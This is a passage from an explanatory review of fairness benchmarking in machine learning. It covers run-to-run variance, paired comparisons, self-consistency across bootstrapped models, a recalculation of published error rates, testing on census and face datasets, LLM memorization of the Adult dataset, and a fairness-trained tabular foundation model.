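The true correlation is unknown, and Barrainkua and colleagues object to using one value for every method because some methods are more sensitive than others to changes in the training data. They split the German Credit dataset into ten parts in 10,000 different ways and plotted the results of several fairness methods. The averages still varied from one split to another, and the equal opportunity results varied more than the accuracies.

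### Comparing two methods on the same runs

A comparison between two methods is much more precise if both use the same splits and seeds. In this made-up example, each column is one split and seed, and the figures are gaps in percentage points.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 3.2 |
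| Fairness method | 16 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

If the two methods had used unrelated runs, the two-point difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Because the runs are paired, the researcher can use the standard deviation of the differences, which is 1.0 points. This gives a standard error of 1.0/√5, or 0.45 points, so the improvement is clear.

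Pairing works here because a split that produces a large gap for one method tends to produce a large gap for the other, and subtracting one gap from the other removes the variation they share. Using the same split for both methods should nearly always help. Using the same seed helps when both models respond to it in the same way, as small networks do to the order of the data. It may help little with deep networks, where even differences in rounding can lead two runs to different results. Pairing doesn't make the runs independent, because the differences still come from one dataset.

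A difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. Barrainkua and colleagues ask the researcher to choose a margin for each measure, such as one point for accuracy and two for the gap. They then estimate the probability that two methods differ by less than the margin on every measure, and the probability that one method is better on every measure.

Reporting only the best seed is misleading. If gaps on Adult follow a bell curve with a mean of 14.16 points and a standard deviation of 3.12, the smallest of ten gaps will be about 9.4 points on average, and the smallest of 50 about 7.1. A researcher who ran ten seeds could therefore appear to cut the gap by almost five points without using any fairness method. Researchers can legitimately pick a seed on validation data and report its result on separate test data, provided the baseline gets the same number of attempts.

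### Too few people in the test data

More seeds can't make up for a small test group. Suppose a group has 100 people with a positive label in the test data, and a model's true positive rate is 0.6. The standard error from the choice of test people is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Retraining the model with other seeds and testing it on the same 100 people doesn't reduce the test sampling error if the models mostly agree on whom to accept. Suppose the seed alone changes the rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging ten seeds reduces the uncertainty from the seed to 0.95 points, but the total uncertainty is still 5.0 points. With 1,000 seeds, the total is 4.9. Halving the test sampling error would take 400 people with a positive label.

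New splits put new people in the test set, but only until everyone in the dataset has been tested. If the dataset contains 500 people from this group with a positive label, the error cannot fall below about 2.2 points, no matter how many splits the researcher uses.

Barrainkua and colleagues estimate this uncertainty for accuracy and fairness together. They start from each group's counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. They then simulate many other sets of counts that are plausible given the observed ones, and calculate the accuracy and the gap for each set. This also works for a model that someone else has trained, since it needs only the model's predictions.

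### Signed and absolute gaps

Suppose five runs have gaps of +4, −3, +2, −4 and +1 points, where plus means the model favours men and minus means it favours women. The average gap is zero. If the researcher drops the signs first, the average is 2.8 points. A paper that averages absolute gaps will therefore report unfairness even when its method doesn't consistently favour either group.

Averaging absolute gaps over more runs doesn't bring the result to zero, even when the signed gaps average zero. If the signed gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the absolute gaps will average about 2.4 points over any large number of runs. A method can lower that average just by making its results vary less from run to run.

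The signed average shows whether the training procedure tends to favour a particular group, and the absolute average shows how unequal a single trained model is likely to be. When a gap is large compared with its standard deviation, the two averages are nearly the same size. Han and colleagues report an equal opportunity gap of 20.05 ± 3.95 points between racial groups on COMPAS. This is about five standard deviations from zero, so taking absolute values could not have produced it.

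### 101 models, one person

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim about averaging. They studied how often a change in the training data changes the prediction a particular person receives. They split each dataset into training and test sets, then made 101 new training sets by drawing people at random, with repeats allowed, from the original training set. They trained a model on each new set and tested all 101 models on the same people. They did this for ten splits of each dataset, or five for the largest datasets, and kept other sources of randomness fixed as far as they could.

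For each person in the test data, they calculated self-consistency, which is the chance that two of the models picked at random agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B0 × B1 / (B × (B − 1)).

B is the number of models, B0 the number that answer "no", and B1 the number that answer "yes". If 80 of the 101 models answer "yes" and 21 answer "no", self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 21 × 80)/(101 × 100) = 0.67. It is 1 if the models are unanimous and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. The formula doesn't use the target label, so 101 models that all make the same mistake have a self-consistency of 1.

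Cooper and colleagues used several types of model, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, which means the models split almost evenly on what to predict for them. Predictions on Adult were more consistent, with most people above 0.9, but less so for men than for women. Such differences between groups were rare in the other datasets.

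To avoid arbitrary answers, the researchers combined the 101 models into an ensemble that takes a majority vote but gives no answer if self-consistency is below 0.75. In practice, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. A second version replaces each of the 101 models with a small ensemble of its own, which makes the votes steadier. These are the results for random forests on Adult:

| | Individual models | Ensemble | Ensemble of ensembles |
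|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, women | 9.0% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Error rate, men | 21.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Women who get no answer | None | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Men who get no answer | None | 28.4% | 5.4% |

The error rates cover only the people who got an answer. Much of the improvement comes from leaving out hard cases, since the error rate among people without an answer was close to 40%.

Cooper and colleagues concluded that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for this variation, before anyone applies a fairness method. They name two exceptions, Adult and the comparison of men with women on a newer census task, predicting employment in California. They suspected that earlier papers had reported larger gaps because those papers tested only a few models, and they questioned whether these datasets needed fairness methods. They also found results close to fair on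 much larger mortgage datasets, one of which has 576,978 applications.

### What the error rates are shares of

This conclusion depends heavily on how Cooper and colleagues calculated their error rates. They define the false negative rate in the usual way, as the share of people with a positive label whom the model labels negative, but the figures in their appendix don't fit that definition.

For random forests on Adult, the reported false negative rates are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, and the false positive rates are 3.7% and 9.7%. For each group, the two rates add up to the overall error rate, apart from rounding (3.7 + 5.3 = 9.0 for women), and the same is true of the other datasets. This happens if both rates are shares of the whole group, so the 5.3% means that 5.3% of all women are high earners whom the models missed.

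The appendix gives enough information to calculate the usual rates. The models predicted a high income for 9.8% of all women, correctly for 6.1% and wrongly for 3.7%. They missed another 5.3% who did have a high income, which brings the total of high earners to 11.4%, matching the base rate for women in Adult. The usual false negative rate for women is therefore 5.3/11.4, or about 46%. For men it is 11.6/31.7, or about 37%. The models miss a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, although the printed figure is lower for women.

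The same calculation changes the results on several other datasets. The recalculated gaps below, in percentage points, are accurate only to about a point because they are calculated from rounded averages.

| Dataset, model and groups | False negative gap: printed | Recalculated | False positive gap: printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest, by sex | 6.3 | 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
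| COMPAS, logistic regression, by race | 2.4 | 16 | 2.1 | 8 |
| California income, logistic regression, by race | 0.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| New York mortgages, logistic regression, by race | 3.0 | 5 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Taiwan Credit, logistic regression, by sex | 2.4 | Under 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The printed false negative figure equals the usual false negative rate multiplied by the group's base rate. A group with few positive labels therefore has a low figure even if the model misses many of its positives. On COMPAS, where a positive label means the person reoffended, the models missed about 53% of the white people who reoffended and 37% of the non-white people who did. But a larger share of the non-white people had reoffended, which made the two printed figures nearly equal (20.7% and 18.3%).

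Results from Han and colleagues support the recalculated figures. They trained neural networks on data from the same 195,665 Californians and found an average equal opportunity gap of 6.2 points by race, close to the recalculated 6 points and far from the printed zero. They also found a 20-point gap on COMPAS after averaging over ten runs.

The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair therefore doesn't hold for equal opportunity or equalized odds. It holds for some datasets, such as Taiwan Credit, and for some comparisons of overall error rates, which the problem doesn't affect. On COMPAS, for example, the logistic regressions had average error rates of 33.0% for non-white people and 33.2% for white people.

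The results on self-consistency and the warning about relying on a single model are also unaffected. Across individual random forests on COMPAS, the gap in error rates ranged from 9 points higher for non-white people to 7 points higher for white people.

Cooper and colleagues also mention a follow-up by Ko and colleagues, who found that fairness can emerge from ensembles of deep networks without a fairness method. That result is about models voting together, which differs from averaging their individual gaps.

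### The average model and the deployed model

An organisation normally deploys one model, so the people it assesses are affected by that model's gap in error rates between groups. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the average gap they report may not match that of any individual model. They averaged each group's error rate over all the models before subtracting one average from the other, so gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

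An ensemble can be deployed as a single model, but its gap can differ greatly from the average gap of its members. Suppose groups A and B each have ten qualified people. Every model accepts the same six people in group A. Every model also accepts six in group B, but which six varies, and each person is accepted by 60% of the models. Every model then has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is zero. A majority vote accepts six people in group A and all ten in group B, a gap of 40 points. If the ensemble gives no answer when self-consistency is below 0.75, nobody in group B gets an answer.

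Abstaining also makes the gap harder to interpret. For random forests on Adult, the published difference in false negatives fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points with the first ensemble, but the recalculated gap among people who got an answer rose from about 10 to 17 points. About four in ten high earners of each sex got no answer. If these people count as missed, the ensemble correctly identified about 32% of high-earning women and 42% of high-earning men, a gap of 10 points.

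Neither figure is the gap that people would experience, because another person or system would have to decide the remaining cases. Cooper and colleagues argue that passing uncertain cases to another process may be better than answering arbitrarily. That is reasonable, but the fairness of the whole system then depends partly on a process that the benchmark doesn't test.

### What a paper should report

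The most useful addition to a fairness paper would be the number of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives for each group in every run. For ten runs and two groups, this is only 80 numbers per method. Readers could use them to calculate any of the usual gaps between groups, signed or absolute, check the denominator of each rate, and see how many people in the smallest group have a positive label.

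A paper should also explain what its ± means and calculate it from the gap in each split. For the false positive gap on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report 2.1 ± 1.8 points in the main text but 2.1 ± 0.0 in the appendix. Both groups' rates have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The appendix seems to subtract one standard deviation from the other, which would make a gap look perfectly stable whenever the two standard deviations are equal. The 1.8 is correct if the two rates vary independently (√(1.3² + 1.3²) = 1.8). Taking the standard deviation of the gaps across splits avoids this assumption.

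Readers also need to know:

- how many runs there were, and whether the seed, the split or the training data changed between them;
- the average difference from the baseline on the same splits and seeds, with its standard error and any correction for overlapping data;
- how many settings and seeds the researchers tried for each method, and which data they used to choose among them;
- whether the reported gap belongs to a typical single model, an average over models or an ensemble;
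- for a model that can abstain, how many people in each group got no answer, and how the gap changes if those people count as rejected.

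## Testing the results on other data

A result on Adult, CelebA or UTKFace can fail to hold on other data in two ways. A trained model may show a different gap between groups when researchers test it on new people, and a fairness method may work less well when researchers use it to train a model on new data. The first can happen even if the method would still work when used on new training data, so researchers need to say which of the two they tested.

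### Five census tasks in every state

After rebuilding Adult, Ding and colleagues released folktables, a software package that creates new prediction tasks from US census surveys. Its five ready-made tasks use the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million households a year and which they are legally required to answer. These are the tasks for 2018, with the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer and of a gradient boosted tree.

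| Task | People included | Rows | Same answer for all | Boosted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Has public health insurance | Under 65, income under $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

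Each task is available for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets.

Ding and colleagues trained a boosted tree on the income task in each state and applied three fairness methods to see whether they worked equally well everywhere. Adjusting the thresholds to equalize positive prediction rates across groups reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. Learning fair representations (LFR) cut the demographic parity gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Base rates probably explain part of this variation, because there is less to equalize where the groups have similar incomes. Testing a method in only one state could have made its accuracy loss look very small or quite large.

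Ding and colleagues also trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap between racial groups could each go up or down. Thresholds that gave equal rates in the training state often gave unequal rates in other states.

The formula for positive predictions explains how this can happen. Suppose a classifier selects 20% of each group in a state where the base rates are 30% for group A and 10% for group B. In group A it finds two thirds of the positives and makes no false positives. In group B it finds all the positives and wrongly accepts one ninth of the negatives. If the same classifier is used in a state where both base rates are 20%, and its error rates stay the same, it selects 13.3% of group A and 28.9% of group B. The gap in selection rates grows from zero to almost 16 percentage points with no change to the model.

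One possible answer is to train a separate model in each state. With adjusted thresholds, this gave 80.2% accuracy nationally, compared with 79.2% for a single national model, and both had a national gap of under one point between White and Black people. But state models were also about a point more accurate before any fairness method was applied, so the benefit seems to come from local training itself. The national gap can hide opposite gaps in different states, which matters to a lender that operates in only one of them.

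### From 2014 to 2018, and from 1994 to 2018

Results varied less over time than between places. Ding and colleagues trained models on national income data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a model for a few years, but it is weak evidence about longer periods or sudden changes, since those four years included no recession.

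The researchers also compared their rebuilt version of Adult with the 2018 income data, using a boosted tree without any fairness method.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the gap remained after 24 years and with 32 times as much data. It would be a mistake to conclude that it grew, because the 1994 rate for Black people comes from a small group and is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The $50,000 threshold was also lower relative to incomes in the 2018 task, where 37% of people earned more than that, compared with about 24% in Adult.

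They argue that tables differ from photographs. A clear photograph contains enough to tell whether someone is wearing glasses, so more and better data can push the errors towards zero for every group. A person's age, job and schooling don't determine their income, so some errors will remain, and someone has to decide how to distribute them among groups. The argument holds for glasses but not for every label in CelebA. Annotators disagree about "Attractive" on more than a third of the faces, so no amount of data would bring the errors on that label to zero.

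The census tasks cover only the United States, and the standard income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold, though the package offers others. On the address task, even the boosted tree is barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, so a small gap between groups on that task means little. Ding and colleagues say they built the tasks to compare methods, not to measure inequality in American life.

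### Face models on photographs from elsewhere

In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) tested how well face models work on photographs from new sources. They built the FairFace dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with similar numbers from seven racial groups. They trained the same type of image network separately on UTKFace, CelebA, FairFace and another set of faces.

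On its own dataset, the UTKFace model recognized gender correctly for 93.5% of white people and 92.5% of non-white people. On FairFace, those figures fell to 86.0% and 82.3%, and the gap grew from one percentage point to almost four.

For a harder test, Kärkkäinen and Joo collected faces that none of the models had trained on. These came from Twitter users in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, from news outlets, and from pictures of protests and other public events. The table shows how accurately the models recognized gender, averaged over the three sources.

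| Training data | Everyone | Women | Men | White | Non-white | Children under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 90.4% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 65.4% |
| CelebA | 87.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 53.0% |
| FairFace | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 83.3% |

The model trained on UTKFace did worse on women, while the one trained on CelebA did worse on men. (One passage in the paper describes all the rival models as biased towards men, but its results for CelebA show the opposite.) Which group a model does worse on can therefore depend on the training data, even when the network and the test photographs are the same.

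Broad groups also hid large differences. The UTKFace model was right about 97.8% of Indian men but only 73.0% of Middle Eastern women. UTKFace puts Middle Eastern people in its "Others" category, so a test on that dataset could not have shown the result for Middle Eastern women separately.

FairFace's larger size does not fully explain its advantage over UTKFace. When Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on only 9,000 FairFace photographs, its accuracy was still 92.6%, two percentage points above the UTKFace model.

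Shared labelling habits are harder to rule out, because workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled both FairFace and the new test photographs. A model trained on FairFace may have learned how workers there judge faces. This probably matters little for adults' gender and much more for age. The UTKFace model put about 60% of faces in the right age group on its own dataset but only 31% on the new photographs. Some of that drop may occur because crowd workers guess ages differently from the algorithm that labelled UTKFace.

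Kärkkäinen and Joo did not test any fairness methods. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) retrained several such methods on UTKFace, CelebA and FairFace, again to predict gender. They split the test photographs into small groups by combining traits such as race and age with image features such as lighting and blur, then looked for the group with the lowest accuracy.

One of the methods, Group DRO, gives extra weight during training to the groups the model does worst on. With one type of network, it raised the worst group's accuracy on UTKFace from 65.9% to 72.7%, but lowered it on CelebA from 91.4% to 89.6%. The pattern was the same with a second type of network. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would therefore have recommended or rejected the method depending on which one they used.

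The individual figures are uncertain, though. The worst group's starting accuracy on UTKFace, 65.91%, matches 29 correct answers out of 44. If that group did have 44 photographs, the improvement to 72.7% amounts to three more correct answers. Aslam and colleagues also used a single random seed, and the worst of many small groups tends to be one that scored low partly by chance.

### Photographs that people agreed to give

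The models in these face experiments learned from photographs that researchers had gathered without asking the people in them. Sony AI asked for people's consent when it built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

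Everyone shown in FHIBE signed a consent form that explained how others would use the pictures. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. People can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony AI then removes their pictures, tells everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version, and tries to find replacements.

The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, which avoids the guesswork behind UTKFace's race labels. It also allows tests that CelebA cannot support, such as of how well a model works for older women with dark skin. However, combining all four traits gives 1,234 small groups, with a median of nine photographs each, and most participants submitted several.

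Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did worst on a group of African men, while another did best on a group of African women.

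The detailed labels helped the researchers look for causes. Face detectors were more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he". For one detector, a major reason was that more of the men were bald, which made their faces harder to find. Face-matching models had the opposite gap, which Xiang and colleagues traced to women changing their hairstyles more between pictures. A developer who knows this can train the model on more varied hairstyles instead of just more pictures of women.

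Software that detects people in a scene was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset of photographs of people. One of the main factors was how much of the body was visible. When the researchers looked only at pictures showing most of the body, the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant. A dataset can make a model look biased against a group that happens to appear in more awkward poses, and another dataset can reverse the result.

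FHIBE is not representative of the world's population either. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The pictures are less varied than those from the web, and many models performed better on them.

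Paying participants created another problem, because some appear to have submitted photographs of strangers. Sony AI removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. It then checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand and found pictures of 14 of them online. If the rate was the same among everyone else, roughly 55 people in the dataset may not have given consent. The removed pictures more often showed older people and people with lighter skin, two groups that were already scarce.

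The cost of building a dataset like Sony AI's will discourage others from doing the same. Sony AI spent about $308,500 on collecting pictures and $450,000 on checks, legal work and software, not counting the time of 25 staff.

FHIBE also can't replace CelebA and UTKFace in most existing experiments. According to Hutiri and Hoag, users may not train models on it, except to develop tools for measuring or reducing bias, and may not use it to predict gender, race or ethnicity. The ban on prediction rules out the gender task that Tan and colleagues ran on UTKFace. It might also rule out one of Sony AI's own tests, in which a model called CLIP chose between descriptions of a person's gender. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she".

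### Models that may have seen the test data

Researchers could easily keep test data out of training when they trained every model themselves. Large language models, however, are trained on huge collections of text from the web, where copies of Adult have been available for decades. A researcher who uses such a model to predict incomes from Adult records can't be sure that those records were not in its training data.

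Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, checked what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 knew about ten tables. They separated three things:

- **Knowledge** of a dataset, such as its column names and the values each column can take.
- **Learning** from it, such as how education relates to income among the people in it.
- **Memorization** of particular records, beyond what anyone could guess from the general patterns.

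Both models could name Adult's columns and generate records with realistic patterns. Given the first few rows of the file, they could continue it word for word. But when Bordt and colleagues gave them rows from a random place in the file, they couldn't produce the next one. They could do this for some smaller datasets, such as one about passengers on the Titanic. The first rows of Adult probably appear in many tutorials, whereas the rest appears mainly in the data file.

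These results are only partly reassuring, because a failed test can mean either that the model hasn't memorized the data or that the researchers didn't find the right prompt. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated these memorization tests with newer models that anyone can download. On Adult, six models reproduced none of the 250 random rows they were tested on.

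Silvestri and colleagues then tried an easier test. They hid about a fifth of the values in a record and asked the model to choose the right ones from five options. In a second version, they gave the model five complete records and asked it to pick the real one. Across seven models and eight datasets, they found signs of earlier exposure to four of the datasets, and they write that their results contradict the finding of no exposure to Adult.

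However, they set a low standard of proof, calling a model contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. A model that had never seen Adult could pass this test using general knowledge. If a record lists "Husband" and the marital status is missing, "married" is a good guess. The researchers therefore made altered copies of each dataset, including one with meaningless codes instead of names and categories. Success on that copy would be much better evidence that a model had seen the records.

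Many researchers don't check whether a model was trained on the data used to test it. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on using language models with tables. All five relied on public datasets, and none tested whether those datasets were in the models' training data. One of the papers evaluated its system, TabLLM, on Adult and other datasets.

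Nobody seems to have measured what memorization does to a fairness gap, but simple arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose a model remembers the correct label for a share m of the test records in each group and predicts the rest as usual. Then

measured TPR = m + (1 − m) × TPR.

If a model with true positive rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B had memorized 30% of each group's test records, its measured rates would rise to 86% and 72%. The equal opportunity gap would shrink from 20 points to 14, and the model would look fairer and more accurate than it would be with new people. If it had memorized half of group B's records and none of group A's, both measured rates would be 80% and the gap would disappear.

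For Adult, general knowledge of the dataset is the more likely problem, since the tests found no memory of random rows. A researcher might try to make a language model fairer by showing it examples in which men and women earn the same. If the model already knows from Adult that husbands tend to have high incomes, that knowledge could counteract the examples. A poor result might then come from the model's familiarity with Adult, and the same method might work on a table the model had never seen.

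Newer models may memorize more, so researchers would have to repeat these checks for each one. Using data that can't have been in a model's training set is simpler. The Census Bureau publishes a new survey every year, and folktables lets researchers build their own tasks from census data. FHIBE also has some protection, because its terms forbid most training and Sony AI removed pictures it found elsewhere online.

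### A model trained only on invented tables

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, a paper from August 2026, avoids the problem by training a model without any real data. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a very large number of tables. The user gives it some labelled records and some unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

The new model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 computer-generated tables. In each table, one randomly chosen column served as the sensitive attribute. The network was trained to predict the target label from an internal description of each record that revealed as little as possible about that column, which is a form of adversarial debiasing. Because the chosen column varied from table to table, the network had to learn to ignore whatever attribute the user names. The user must supply the groups of the labelled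 people, but not of the people whose labels the model predicts.

The researchers ran 120 tests of FairTFM, covering the five folktables tasks in eight states with sex, race or age as the sensitive attribute. The results are averages for two ordinary models and two versions of FairTFM, one with a weak fairness setting and one with a strong setting.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
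|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points | 14.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points | 13.4 points |
| FairTFM, weak setting | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, strong setting | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points | 7.2 points |

FairTFM had smaller gaps than logistic regression at the same accuracy, even though no real tables were used to train it. The pattern was similar on 12 further tests from six other datasets, including Adult. This is much broader evidence than most fairness papers offer. However, the first 120 tests are not fully independent, because they all come from one survey in one year and many use data from the same people.

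The comparison with TabPFN-2.5, a leading foundation model without a fairness method, is less favorable to FairTFM. The weak version of FairTFM has gaps about a third smaller than TabPFN's. A cruder method, replacing a random third of TabPFN's predictions with the most common answer, would also shrink every gap by a third, because a third of each group would get the same answer. Across the five tasks, the most common answer is right about 64% of the time nationally, so accuracy would fall to roughly 72.7%, only slightly below FairTFM's 72.9%.

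That calculation is rough, since the eight states differ from the country as a whole. It also puts FairTFM at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers built it on a small, simple network to isolate the effect of the fairness training. They trained the same network without the fairness training, and on ten tests it was about as accurate as the weak version of FairTFM but had larger gaps, so the training does reduce the gaps. Nobody yet knows whether it would work as well in a stronger model.

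The researchers also tested FairTFM against stronger alternatives than ordinary models. To predict income in Alabama, they compared it with models they had trained on data from that state using an established fairness method. FairTFM did well when groups were defined by sex, but when they were defined by age, these models had better combinations of accuracy and error-rate gaps. The paper doesn't compare FairTFM with setting separate thresholds for each group, the approach that Cruz and Hardt found hard to beat on census data.

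### The decision behind the prediction

Testing on other data can show that a gap between groups depends on the state, the source of the photographs or the way people pose. Retraining on one dataset would not reveal this. But these tests evaluate only predictions, and none of the datasets records how anyone used a prediction or what happened afterward.

Whether an error does harm depends on how the prediction is used. A model that predicts who has public health insurance could help a charity find people who need to sign up, or help a company avoid customers who might be expensive. Its equal opportunity gap would be the same in both cases. But a person wrongly predicted to have insurance would miss out on the charity's help, while the same error might change nothing when the company uses the model.

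Narrowing the gap between groups can leave one of them worse off. Suppose a lender lowers its threshold for group B so that both groups receive loans at the same rate, and 100 more people in group B get one. Sixty repay and gain from the loan. Forty default, and each is harmed twice as much as each person who repays gains. The demographic parity gap is now zero, but the group has lost more than it gained (60 − 2 × 40 = −20). If the harm from a default only equaled the gain from a repaid loan, the same change would have helped the group. The lender would need records of what happened to borrowers to know which case applied.

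Records of real decisions and their outcomes are hard to obtain. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment data for the loans it refused. Staff may also overrule the model, and applicants may change their behaviour once they know what raises their scores. FHIBE's terms bar its use for testing tools in law enforcement and for certain high-risk uses in work, education and immigration, so researchers will have to study those settings directly to find out whether a model treats people fairly there.
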